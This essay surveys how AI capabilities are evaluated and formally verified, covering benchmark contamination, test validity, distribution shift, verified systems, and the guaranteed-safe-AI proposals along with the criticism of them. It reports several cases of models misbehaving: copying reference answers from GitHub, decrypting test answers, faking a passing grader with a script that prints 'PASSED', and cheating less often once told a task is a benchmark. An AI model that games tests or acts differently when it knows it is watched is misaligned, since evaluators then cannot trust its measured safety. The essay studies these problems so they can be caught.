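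To test whether models had seen SWE-bench Verified tasks in training, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for up to 15 turns per task. Each of the three reproduced the original fix or the exact wording of the description for some tasks. Gemini recited details of a fix, including line numbers, when given only the task's identifier.

Contamination can also hide faulty tests, because a model that has memorized the original fix can pass tests that reject other correct fixes. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description did not specify, and the model's written reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from a later version of the software.

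The effect of contamination on scores is hard to measure. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) found signs of contamination in 13.8% of 513 questions sampled from MMLU, a test of general knowledge. It estimated that contamination raised scores by 3 to 5.4 percentage points, depending on the subject. When the researchers reworded 100 questions to refer to their subject indirectly, the accuracy of six models fell by 7 points on average, but some of that drop may be because the new wording was harder to understand.

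A model with internet access can also find the answers during the test. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports cases in which the model recognised a web-search test and decrypted its answers. On SWE-Bench Pro, Dan and colleagues found that a leading model had copied reference solutions word for word from GitHub, a code-sharing site, on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of those tasks.

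Blocking internet access during an evaluation prevents a model from looking up answers, but the model may still have learned them in training. The best remedy is to use new questions, drawn after the developer has committed to the weights. Proving that old questions were absent from the training data would be much harder, because the developer would have to commit to all the data and prove that training on it produced these weights. Even then, a search for exact matches would miss paraphrases and translations.

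### Whether the test measures what its name suggests

The calculation of a test's score does not use words in the test's name, such as "reasoning" or "safety". *Construct validity* is the extent to which the score supports claims about the ability the test is named for.

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences.

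| Practice | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defined what the benchmark was meant to measure | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence that the benchmark measures it | 53.4% |
| Chose at least some questions by random sampling | 17.1% |
| Used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty | 16.0% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |

Nearly half of the definitions were of contested ideas, such as "harmlessness". The percentages are approximate because two reviewers of the same paper agreed only moderately often.

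A test can overestimate an ability by leaving out the hard cases. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics competition that does not allow calculators. Its problems therefore use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so a high AIME score does not show that a model can calculate with large numbers. A test can also underestimate an ability by requiring something unrelated. About a fifth of the benchmarks require answers in a special format, and a model that solves the problem but gets the format wrong receives no credit.

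Benchmark designers can test formatting separately, choose questions at random from a clearly defined set and ask the same question in several ways. Developers can also make narrower claims. "It fixed 99.4% of these 642 bugs and feature requests, according to these tests" needs much less support than "it can do the work of a software engineer".

### Models that can recognise a test

If a fixed model behaves differently in use than in testing, the cause must be a difference in its inputs. For example, test prompts may be unusually tidy or describe an unlikely emergency.

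Language models are often good at noticing such differences. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to identify which of 746 transcripts came from evaluations (413) and which came from real use (333). They scored the models by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a random evaluation transcript as more test-like than a random real one, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of three companies did better than that company's older ones. Li and colleagues treat these figures as an upper limit on what models notice unprompted, because the question itself suggests that a transcript might be a test. That interpretation assumes the models answered honestly.

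Newer models may more often act on an awareness that they are being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts from automated behaviour audits, signals inside the model linked awareness of a test to a choice it made, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. In the post, cheema criticises Anthropic for saying little about how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

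Evidence is mixed on how much models change their behaviour when they recognise an evaluation. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5's internal signals largely distinguished evaluations from real use, but that this had only modest effects on behaviour. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a larger effect in a small experiment with a task that tempts models to cheat. Adding a sentence that identified the task as a benchmark of agent behaviour reduced Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating from 34% to 7%, while the previous version's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the result very tentative because the work took only a couple of days.

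Models can also do worse in tests. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety evaluations and in similar real situations. All six had lower success rates in the evaluations. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose shifted its results substantially, in one direction when the stated purpose was correct and in the other when it was incorrect. A model that guesses the wrong purpose may therefore look less safe than it is.

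OpenAI has started to directly track the gap between evaluations and ordinary use. A developer can also compare how often a model mentions being tested in each setting, as Beam's developers did. If the model mentions it much more often in evaluations, the evaluations are probably unrealistic. But the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) warns that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

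### When the inputs change

Even a model that never detects that it is being tested can fail on inputs that differ from the test inputs. The size of that difference limits how much its error rate can change.

Let P be the distribution of test images and their correct labels, and Q the distribution in use. The *total variation distance* d between them is the largest difference in the probability that they give to any set A:

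d = max over A of | P(A) − Q(A) |

One such set contains every image that the classifier gets wrong. Its probability is the error rate, so

error rate in use ≤ error rate under test conditions + d

If a classifier's proven error rate is 1% on the test distribution, and the total variation distance between the test and deployment distributions is 0.1, its error rate in use can be as high as 11%. For example, a classifier that gets one of 100 typical test images wrong would get 11 wrong if ten of the others were replaced with pictures of snow-covered signs that it cannot read.

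This bound is useful only to someone who knows d, and small samples are not enough to estimate it. Two sets of 10,000 photographs taken by the same camera on the same road will probably have no image in common. Comparing how often each exact image occurs would then give a distance of 1, the largest possible, even though the true distance is 0.

More sophisticated methods have the same difficulty. Suppose each of the 10¹⁰⁰ possible 20-token prompts is equally likely in tests, but only an unknown, randomly chosen half of them ever occur in use. The distance is then 0.5. But no method can distinguish this case from a distance of 0 until some prompt appears twice in the samples, which becomes likely only after about 10⁵⁰ prompts. Real prompts have more structure, but a method that relies on it needs an assumption about it.

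It is much easier to show that a distance is large. If the distance is d, no method of telling the two sources apart can have an AUROC above

1 − (1 − d)²/2

The highest AUROC in *EvalDetectBench*, 0.89, therefore implies a distance of at least about 0.53 between its evaluation transcripts and its real ones, ignoring sampling error. With d = 0.53, a proved error rate of 1% would allow an error rate of up to 54% in use. Part of this distance exists because different models generated some of the replies, so the prompts alone may be more alike. The real transcripts also come from public sources, which probably do not match any one company's traffic.

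A different assumption can give a better bound. If no input is more than k times as likely in use as in testing, the error rate in use is at most k times the error rate under test conditions. With k = 3, an error rate of 1% becomes at most 3%. But k is no easier to measure. And if snow-covered signs appear in use but never in the test, no value of k is large enough.

The limits for the answer key, sampling and changing inputs can be added together. For the traffic-sign classifier, suppose that at most 2% of the labels are wrong and that d is at most 0.1. Adding these two limits to the observed error rate (3.88%) and the Hoeffding margin (1.2 points) gives, at 95% confidence,

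error rate in use ≤ 3.88% + 2% + 1.2% + 10% ≈ 17.1%

Most of this total comes from d, the one number that nobody can measure well. The developer can avoid needing d by labelling a random sample of images from cars already on the road and calculating a new bound. That bound applies to the conditions in which the cars took the images, so summer images would not cover the first snowfall. To prove something about conditions that no test has sampled, the developer needs a model of the environment.

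### Bugs in verified software

Engineers have more experience with proofs about ordinary software, and their results show where such proofs tend to fall short. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports 16 bugs found during more than eight months of searching three systems with machine-checked proofs, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Such systems keep copies of data on several computers and must keep them consistent even when messages arrive late or a computer crashes.

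| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code and libraries connecting the verified program to the network and disk | 11 | A server crashed if a request arrived in pieces |
| Verification tools | 3 | After the prover crashed, a build tool reported that any program, even an incorrect one, had passed |
| Specification | 2 | A check for a consistency error repeated a condition that was already true, so it could never fail |

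Most of the bugs in the connecting code came from false assumptions about the outside world. For instance, Chapar's proof assumed a reliable network, but the program used connections that can lose or duplicate messages. In another case, code generated from a verified function ran out of memory because the proof did not cover memory use.

The study also gives strong evidence in favour of verification. Fonseca and colleagues found no mistakes in the verified protocols, the rules by which the computers coordinate. They counted 12 protocol bugs in one year of bug reports for four widely used unverified systems, with at least one in each system. The comparison is rough, because the unverified systems were larger and had more features and many more users to find their bugs. But a mistake in a verified protocol can remain only if a matching mistake in the specification or the verifier hides it.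 IronFleet, which had the fewest unverified parts, also had no bugs in its connecting code.

Fonseca and colleagues therefore recommend testing the assumptions around a proof. Their toolkit duplicates network messages and interrupts disk writes. It also deliberately damages the program to see whether verification still succeeds. The toolkit could detect 13 of the 16 bugs. In IronFleet, they changed seven lines to disable the protection against executing a request twice, and the program still passed verification, which exposed a gap in the specification.

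An evaluation also includes code that connects its parts. SWE-Bench Pro originally graded each solution in the same sandbox where the AI agent had been working. Dan and colleagues showed that an agent could get full marks without fixing anything by replacing Python with a script that printed "PASSED". A cryptographic proof that the grading program ran as specified would have been valid even when the agent had fixed nothing. They now apply only the agent's code changes to a clean copy of the project before grading, and have confirmed that each task's reference solution passes and an empty solution fails.

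## Proving safety relative to a model of the world

A theorem that includes a model of the environment can cover untested conditions. Engineers already prove such theorems about small neural controllers in simple physical systems, and some researchers want to extend the method to the most powerful AI.

### Controllers in a closed loop

In a closed loop like the car's, each command changes the state that the network reads next:

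ẋ = f(x, u),  u = N(x)

where x is the state of the system (such as positions and speeds), u is the command from the network N, and ẋ is the rate at which the state changes. The function f is the world model. In most designs the network reads the state at fixed intervals and holds its command constant in between.

*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a friendly competition in which four tools attempted 12 benchmarks of this kind. In one, a network with five layers of 20 units controls the speed of a car travelling at about 30 metres per second, 79 to 100 metres behind another car that suddenly brakes. The tools had to prove that for the next five seconds, the gap never falls below 10 metres plus the distance the rear car covers in 1.4 seconds. All four succeeded, the slowest in 3.2 seconds.

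They did so by computing *reachable sets*, which contain every state the system could be in at a given time. The tool starts with all permitted initial states and bounds the network's possible commands, using the same methods as for a network on its own. It then bounds how the cars can move in the next tenth of a second under those commands, which gives the set for the next step. If no set contains an unsafe state, the property holds.

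Overestimates build up from step to step. Suppose a deviation x starts between −1 and 1, and a controller halves it at each step by adding −x/2. A verifier that doesn't track the link between x and the command would add the range −½ to ½ to the range −1 to 1, and calculate that the next deviation could be as large as 1.5. After ten steps its limit would be about 58, although the true deviation is below 0.001. Real tools track the link, but imperfectly.

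| Benchmark | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | proved, 3.2 s | proved, 2.9 s | proved, 0.5 s |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle, ordinary training | proved, 412 s | proved, 135 s | not proved |
| Same robot, training for robustness | proved, 2.3 s | proved, 22 s | proved, 7.6 s |
| Quadrotor reaching a set altitude | proved, 33 s | proved, 3,466 s | undecided |
| Simple aeroplane | refuted, 6.8 s | refuted, 6.1 s | refuted, 1.9 s |
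| Spacecraft docking | undecided | – | undecided |

Simulated flights on the docking benchmark looked stable, but CORA's reachable set grew until it was useless. Sasaki and colleagues attribute this to the benchmark's nonlinear safety rule, which limits the spacecraft's speed according to its distance from the target.

Some of the verdicts depended on a single modelling assumption. VerticalCAS, a relative of ACAS Xu, tells a pilot whether to climb or descend, and the pilot can respond more or less sharply. For an aircraft initially descending at 22.5 feet per second, the tools proved that it avoids the other aircraft if the pilot always chooses the middle response, but found a collision course if the pilot always chooses the worst one. In a pendulum benchmark, three tools proved that the controller works when it updates its command every 0.05 seconds. The fourth tool, immrax, modelled the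 updates as continuous and found that the controller fails.

None of the networks has more than about a thousand units. Their inputs are positions and speeds rather than camera images, so nobody had to specify what a pedestrian looks like.

### Lyapunov and barrier functions

The competition's properties cover at most 40 seconds. To prove that a property holds for all future time, engineers look for a function of the system's state whose value can only change in a safe direction.

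A *Lyapunov function* V proves that a system settles at a target. It is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and falls whenever the system moves. For the controller that halves its deviation, V(x) = x² works because each step divides V by four. This argument covers every starting point and any number of steps, whereas the crude reachable sets grew without limit.

A *barrier function* B proves that a system never enters an unsafe state. It must meet three conditions:

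- B is zero or negative in every starting state.
- B is positive in every unsafe state.
- B cannot rise from zero or below to a positive value as the system moves.

Consider a car that brakes for an obstacle. Let v be its speed, d the distance left, μ the friction between tyres and road, and g = 9.81 m/s². An engineer who assumes that μ is at least 0.5 can use

B = v²/(2 × 0.5 × g) − d

which is the stopping distance at friction 0.5 minus the distance left. Under full braking, B changes at the rate v(1 − μ/0.5), so it never rises if μ is at least 0.5. At 20 m/s with a gap of 45 m, the stopping distance is 40.8 m and B starts at −4.2. A collision would require B to be positive, so the car stops in time.

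On ice with μ = 0.3, the car needs 68 m to stop, so it hits the obstacle at about 11.6 m/s (42 km/h). The theorem remains true because it concerns only roads with friction of at least 0.5. The theorem also assumes that the brakes act at once. At 20 m/s, a delay of just over a fifth of a second uses up the 4.2 m margin, even on a road where the friction assumption holds.

Finding a suitable function by hand may be hopeless for a complicated system. In *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 plan for a British research programme, Ammann suggests training a neural network to serve as the certificate. A small trusted program would then check that the network meets the conditions.

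### Monitoring the assumptions

A safety proof for a car may assume a certain road friction, but that assumption can be checked while the car is driving. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, recommend monitoring a system in use for signs that its world model is wrong. They add that switching the system off is often unsafe, as with the controller of a moving car, so it needs a trustworthy backup that can bring it to a safe state.

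A car could estimate friction from the grip of its tyres and the air temperature. If it could no longer rule out μ = 0.3, the backup controller could slow the car to 16.3 m/s, the highest speed from which it can stop within 45 m at that friction. The controller has to do this before an obstacle appears, because detecting the ice during an emergency stop is too late.

This arrangement replaces the assumption that friction is at least 0.5 with the assumption that the monitor will detect lower friction in time. The second assumption is weaker and easier to test, but it can still be false. A monitor can miss a short patch of black ice, and it checks only for problems that somebody thought of.

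Dalrymple and colleagues also show how doubt about the model weakens a guarantee. If the model has at most a chance ε of being wrong at each step, a property proved for n steps holds in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

With ε at one in a million and ten steps a second, this gives 96.5% for an hour of driving and 70% for ten hours. The developer also has to justify ε, which by the 3/n rule would take three million independent steps without a deviation, under the conditions in which people will use the car.

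### The proposal for guaranteed safe AI

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose using proofs to control AI, even superhuman AI. They want AI to write software that comes with a proof of its compliance, and they want hardware that runs only such software. Secure devices, which they call provable contracts, would check that a formal rule is met before a drone flies or a laboratory machine starts. Their central argument is that no system, however intelligent, can do what is provably impossible. People could check the proofs with a simple program, so they would not have to trust the AI that wrote them.

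They expect that most of this software will not consist of neural networks, which look too messy to verify. Networks would learn how to do a task, and other AI tools would extract the method and rewrite it as ordinary code. Max Tegmark gives a small example in his talk *Provably Safe AI*. A recurrent network learned to add binary numbers, an automatic tool turned what it had learned into Python code, and the verification language Dafny proved that the method adds all numbers correctly. Binary addition has an exact definition and a short algorithm, so the example shows little about tasks such as driving or conversation.

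Tegmark and Omohundro claim that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it that a powerful AI could find. They base this on Gödel's completeness theorem, which implies that if a property can't be proven from a set of axioms, some model of those axioms violates it. But that model need not be the real world. For example, if the axioms about a road don't specify its friction, one of their models includes ice, even if the car only ever drives in a heated hall.

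Dalrymple and colleagues, including Tegmark and Omohundro, propose a broader framework with three parts: a world model, a *safety specification* that defines which effects on the world are acceptable, and a verifier. The verifier can guarantee a limit on the probability of harm instead of proving that harm never happens.

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks the options for the world model, the safety specification and the verifier by how much safety each would provide if it worked. The options for the world model range from having none, through a trained black-box simulator and causal models that human experts have fully checked, to models proved consistent with the laws of physics. For the verifier, the paper considers testing alone inadequate and calls for a calculated bound on the risk or on how much remains unchecked.

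A world model in this sense can allow a range of human behaviour rather than predict what people will do, and the verifier then has to prove safety for the whole range. For example, a model for a self-driving car might let a pedestrian move in any direction at up to 3 m/s. A pedestrian 12 m from the car's path then needs at least four seconds to reach it. But someone standing at the kerb could step out at any moment, so a car with this model would have to be very cautious and drive slowly past people waiting at a bus stop.

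When nobody can write a model by hand, a system could learn one from data. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes learning simplified models that a verifier can analyse and whose simplification error can be measured. Yu (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, warns that accurate predictions are not enough to show that a world model is safe. For example, a model could predict stopping distances well on 99 dry days but get them wrong on the one icy day.

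### Objections and replies

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds supports formal verification as one method among several but argues that its advocates overclaim. One of his objections is that even a small language model has far too many weights for verification tools to handle. Dalrymple and colleagues' framework partly avoids this problem, because the verifier can check each output before it takes effect without analysing the network that produced it. This works when the output is a short plan or a piece of code. If a network has to steer continuously, someone must still verify either the network or a simpler controller that can override it.

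Tegmark and Omohundro also propose replacing the network with ordinary code, which they expect to perform just as well. Hatfield-Dodds doubts that software people can read will match machine learning on the tasks it does best. The results so far support his view, since the binary adder is far simpler than a language model.

He also argues that a world model only moves the problem, because someone now has to show that the model matches reality. He would rather spend the effort asking directly what could go wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every safety method relies on beliefs about the world, and that a world model makes those beliefs explicit. The braking example partly supports them. The theorem identifies friction and brake delay as the quantities to measure and gives the values at which the guarantee fails. A million miles of safe driving would not provide that information. But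 explicit assumptions can still be false, and the model leaves out any that nobody thought of.

Critics have also pointed out that no product in use comes with a proof of how it will behave in the physical world. For example, NASA's engineers formally verified part of the computer system that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars. They proved that this part's digital design was free of certain errors, but not that the rover would land safely. Supporters reply that formal methods are rare because they have been expensive, and that AI is reducing the cost while making attacks more dangerous.

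A related objection is that people and ecosystems are too complicated to simulate, and that nobody can measure their starting state precisely enough. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that a perfect theory of physics would not reveal whether a molecule is poisonous, because that also depends on facts about human cells. Supporters answer that a proof often needs no simulation. For instance, a frictionless weight on a spring keeps the same total energy, so it can never move beyond a fixed distance. Barrier functions also prove limits on a system's behavior without simulating it. This is a good reply for engineered machines, but nobody has found a comparable law for how a population responds to misinformation.

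Hostile AI makes the standard harder to meet. Bridges that follow the profession's design rules rarely fall, but those rules are written for engineers who want the bridge to stand. An AI system with other aims could search for a design that obeys every written rule and still collapses. Attackers can also exploit physical details that the model leaves out. Dalrymple and colleagues note that people have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of the hardware. They propose extending the proofs to sensors and chips, which requires a model of everything an attacker could physically do.

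Finally, a buyer has to know that the machine they receive matches the one described in the proof. A manufacturer could leave out a part or add a hidden one. Tegmark and Omohundro propose hardware that erases its secret keys if it detects tampering. This would help against tampering after manufacture, but not against a dishonest manufacturer. Ammann lists the same problem among the programme's open challenges.

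A conservative bound can be useful even if it doesn't guarantee what will happen in the world. A car that provably stops on any road with a friction coefficient above 0.5 has one less way to fail, and its developers can concentrate their tests on ice and slow brakes. The objections are much stronger against the claim that proof alone can make superhuman AI safe.

### The example of DNA synthesis

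Both sides use machines that make DNA to order as a test case. Tegmark and Omohundro describe a world in which such machines "would not operate without a proof of safety", so terrorists could not use one to make a virus. Dalrymple and colleagues give, as one example, an AI system that verifies that the risk of harmful uses of any given sequence stays below a set limit. Its world model would describe the relationship between molecular structure and disease.

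Hatfield-Dodds calls this a request for "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Scientists don't know what all human DNA does. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of a cell engineered to have a minimal set of genes. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, which are more complicated. Harm also depends on what people do with a sequence after the machine makes it. The critics are clearly right about this version of the proposal.

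Dalrymple and colleagues also mention a much narrower goal, machines that provably cannot make certain pathogens. One way to approach it is to require a digital signature from a biosafety authority:

for every sequence s: the machine makes s ⇒ the authority has signed s

This property involves software, cryptography and a hardware lock, all of which engineers know how to specify, and no biology. Given a model of the attacks the machine has to withstand, a proof would show that a customer could not use persuasion or hacking to get it to make an unsigned sequence.

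The proof would not establish that signed sequences are harmless. The authority could approve a dangerous sequence by mistake, someone could steal its signing key, or a buyer could find an older machine without the lock. Human experts would still judge the biological risk, as biosafety committees do now, but the machine could no longer make a sequence without the authority's signature.

### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

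The largest public test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, which began in 2024 under David Dalrymple at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder. It originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in areas such as energy under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that checks its outputs.

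In November 2025 the programme changed course. According to *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview with Dalrymple, ARIA had been about to choose a team to develop specialised AI for writing models and proofs. General-purpose systems had improved so quickly that Dalrymple expected them to gain most of these abilities anyway, so ARIA cancelled the competition. He wanted to build a broader set of tools instead, and suggested a first demonstration: a formally verified firewall to protect connections between power stations, water systems and air traffic control that now run over the internet.

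Ammann, who now directs the programme, reports that the £18 million set aside for machine learning went to these tools. International agreement on gatekeepers had also become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient to AI, starting with cybersecurity. Ammann cites an earlier American military programme in which verified software, including the operating-system kernel seL4, withstood sustained attacks by expert testers, even on a helicopter with people on board. Those tests examined whether hackers could take over the software and did not establish whether the helicopter could crash.

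The new focus fits the critics' view that proofs work best inside computers, where engineers can write exact models. Ammann gives different reasons for the focus, including the urgency of AI-assisted cyberattacks, and still plans to move on to energy, transport and medical devices. The programme ends in 2027, which leaves little time to test these harder cases.

### What cheap proofs change

Tegmark and Omohundro divided the work into four steps: discovering a method, specifying what the code must do, writing the code, and proving that it meets the specification. In 2023 they considered the last two the hardest, and the best result they could cite was a system that proved 82.6% of the theorems in one library. AI systems have since written formal proofs, millions of lines long, of famous theorems. Their forecast was therefore right on this point, and sceptics had been too cautious.

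Several parts of the proposal become more realistic when proofs take little effort to produce. An AI system can try thousands of candidate barrier functions, since a wrong one wastes only computing time. It can rewrite old software with proofs attached, or redo a proof whenever the code changes. Dalrymple and colleagues add that AI could criticise a draft specification and find cases where two versions of it differ.

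But a better prover cannot prove a false property. If a controller fails, as the aeroplane's did in the competition, someone has to retrain it or restrict its use. Reasoning also cannot reveal how slippery a road is. Someone has to measure it, and on a winter morning the measurement may be out of date within an hour.

Ammann expects that as proofs become more common, trust will depend mainly on the specifications and assumptions behind them. He wants tools that help people find hidden assumptions and unexpected cases. Expert review could become the slowest part of the work, since AI can produce models and specifications faster than experts can read them.

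Mistakes in a specification may also do more harm when an AI system writes the proof. A person who spends months on a proof has many chances to notice that the property is wrong, while an AI system can return a finished program and proof within hours. If asked for a car that never hits anything, it could supply a car that never moves, along with a valid proof that it meets the specification.
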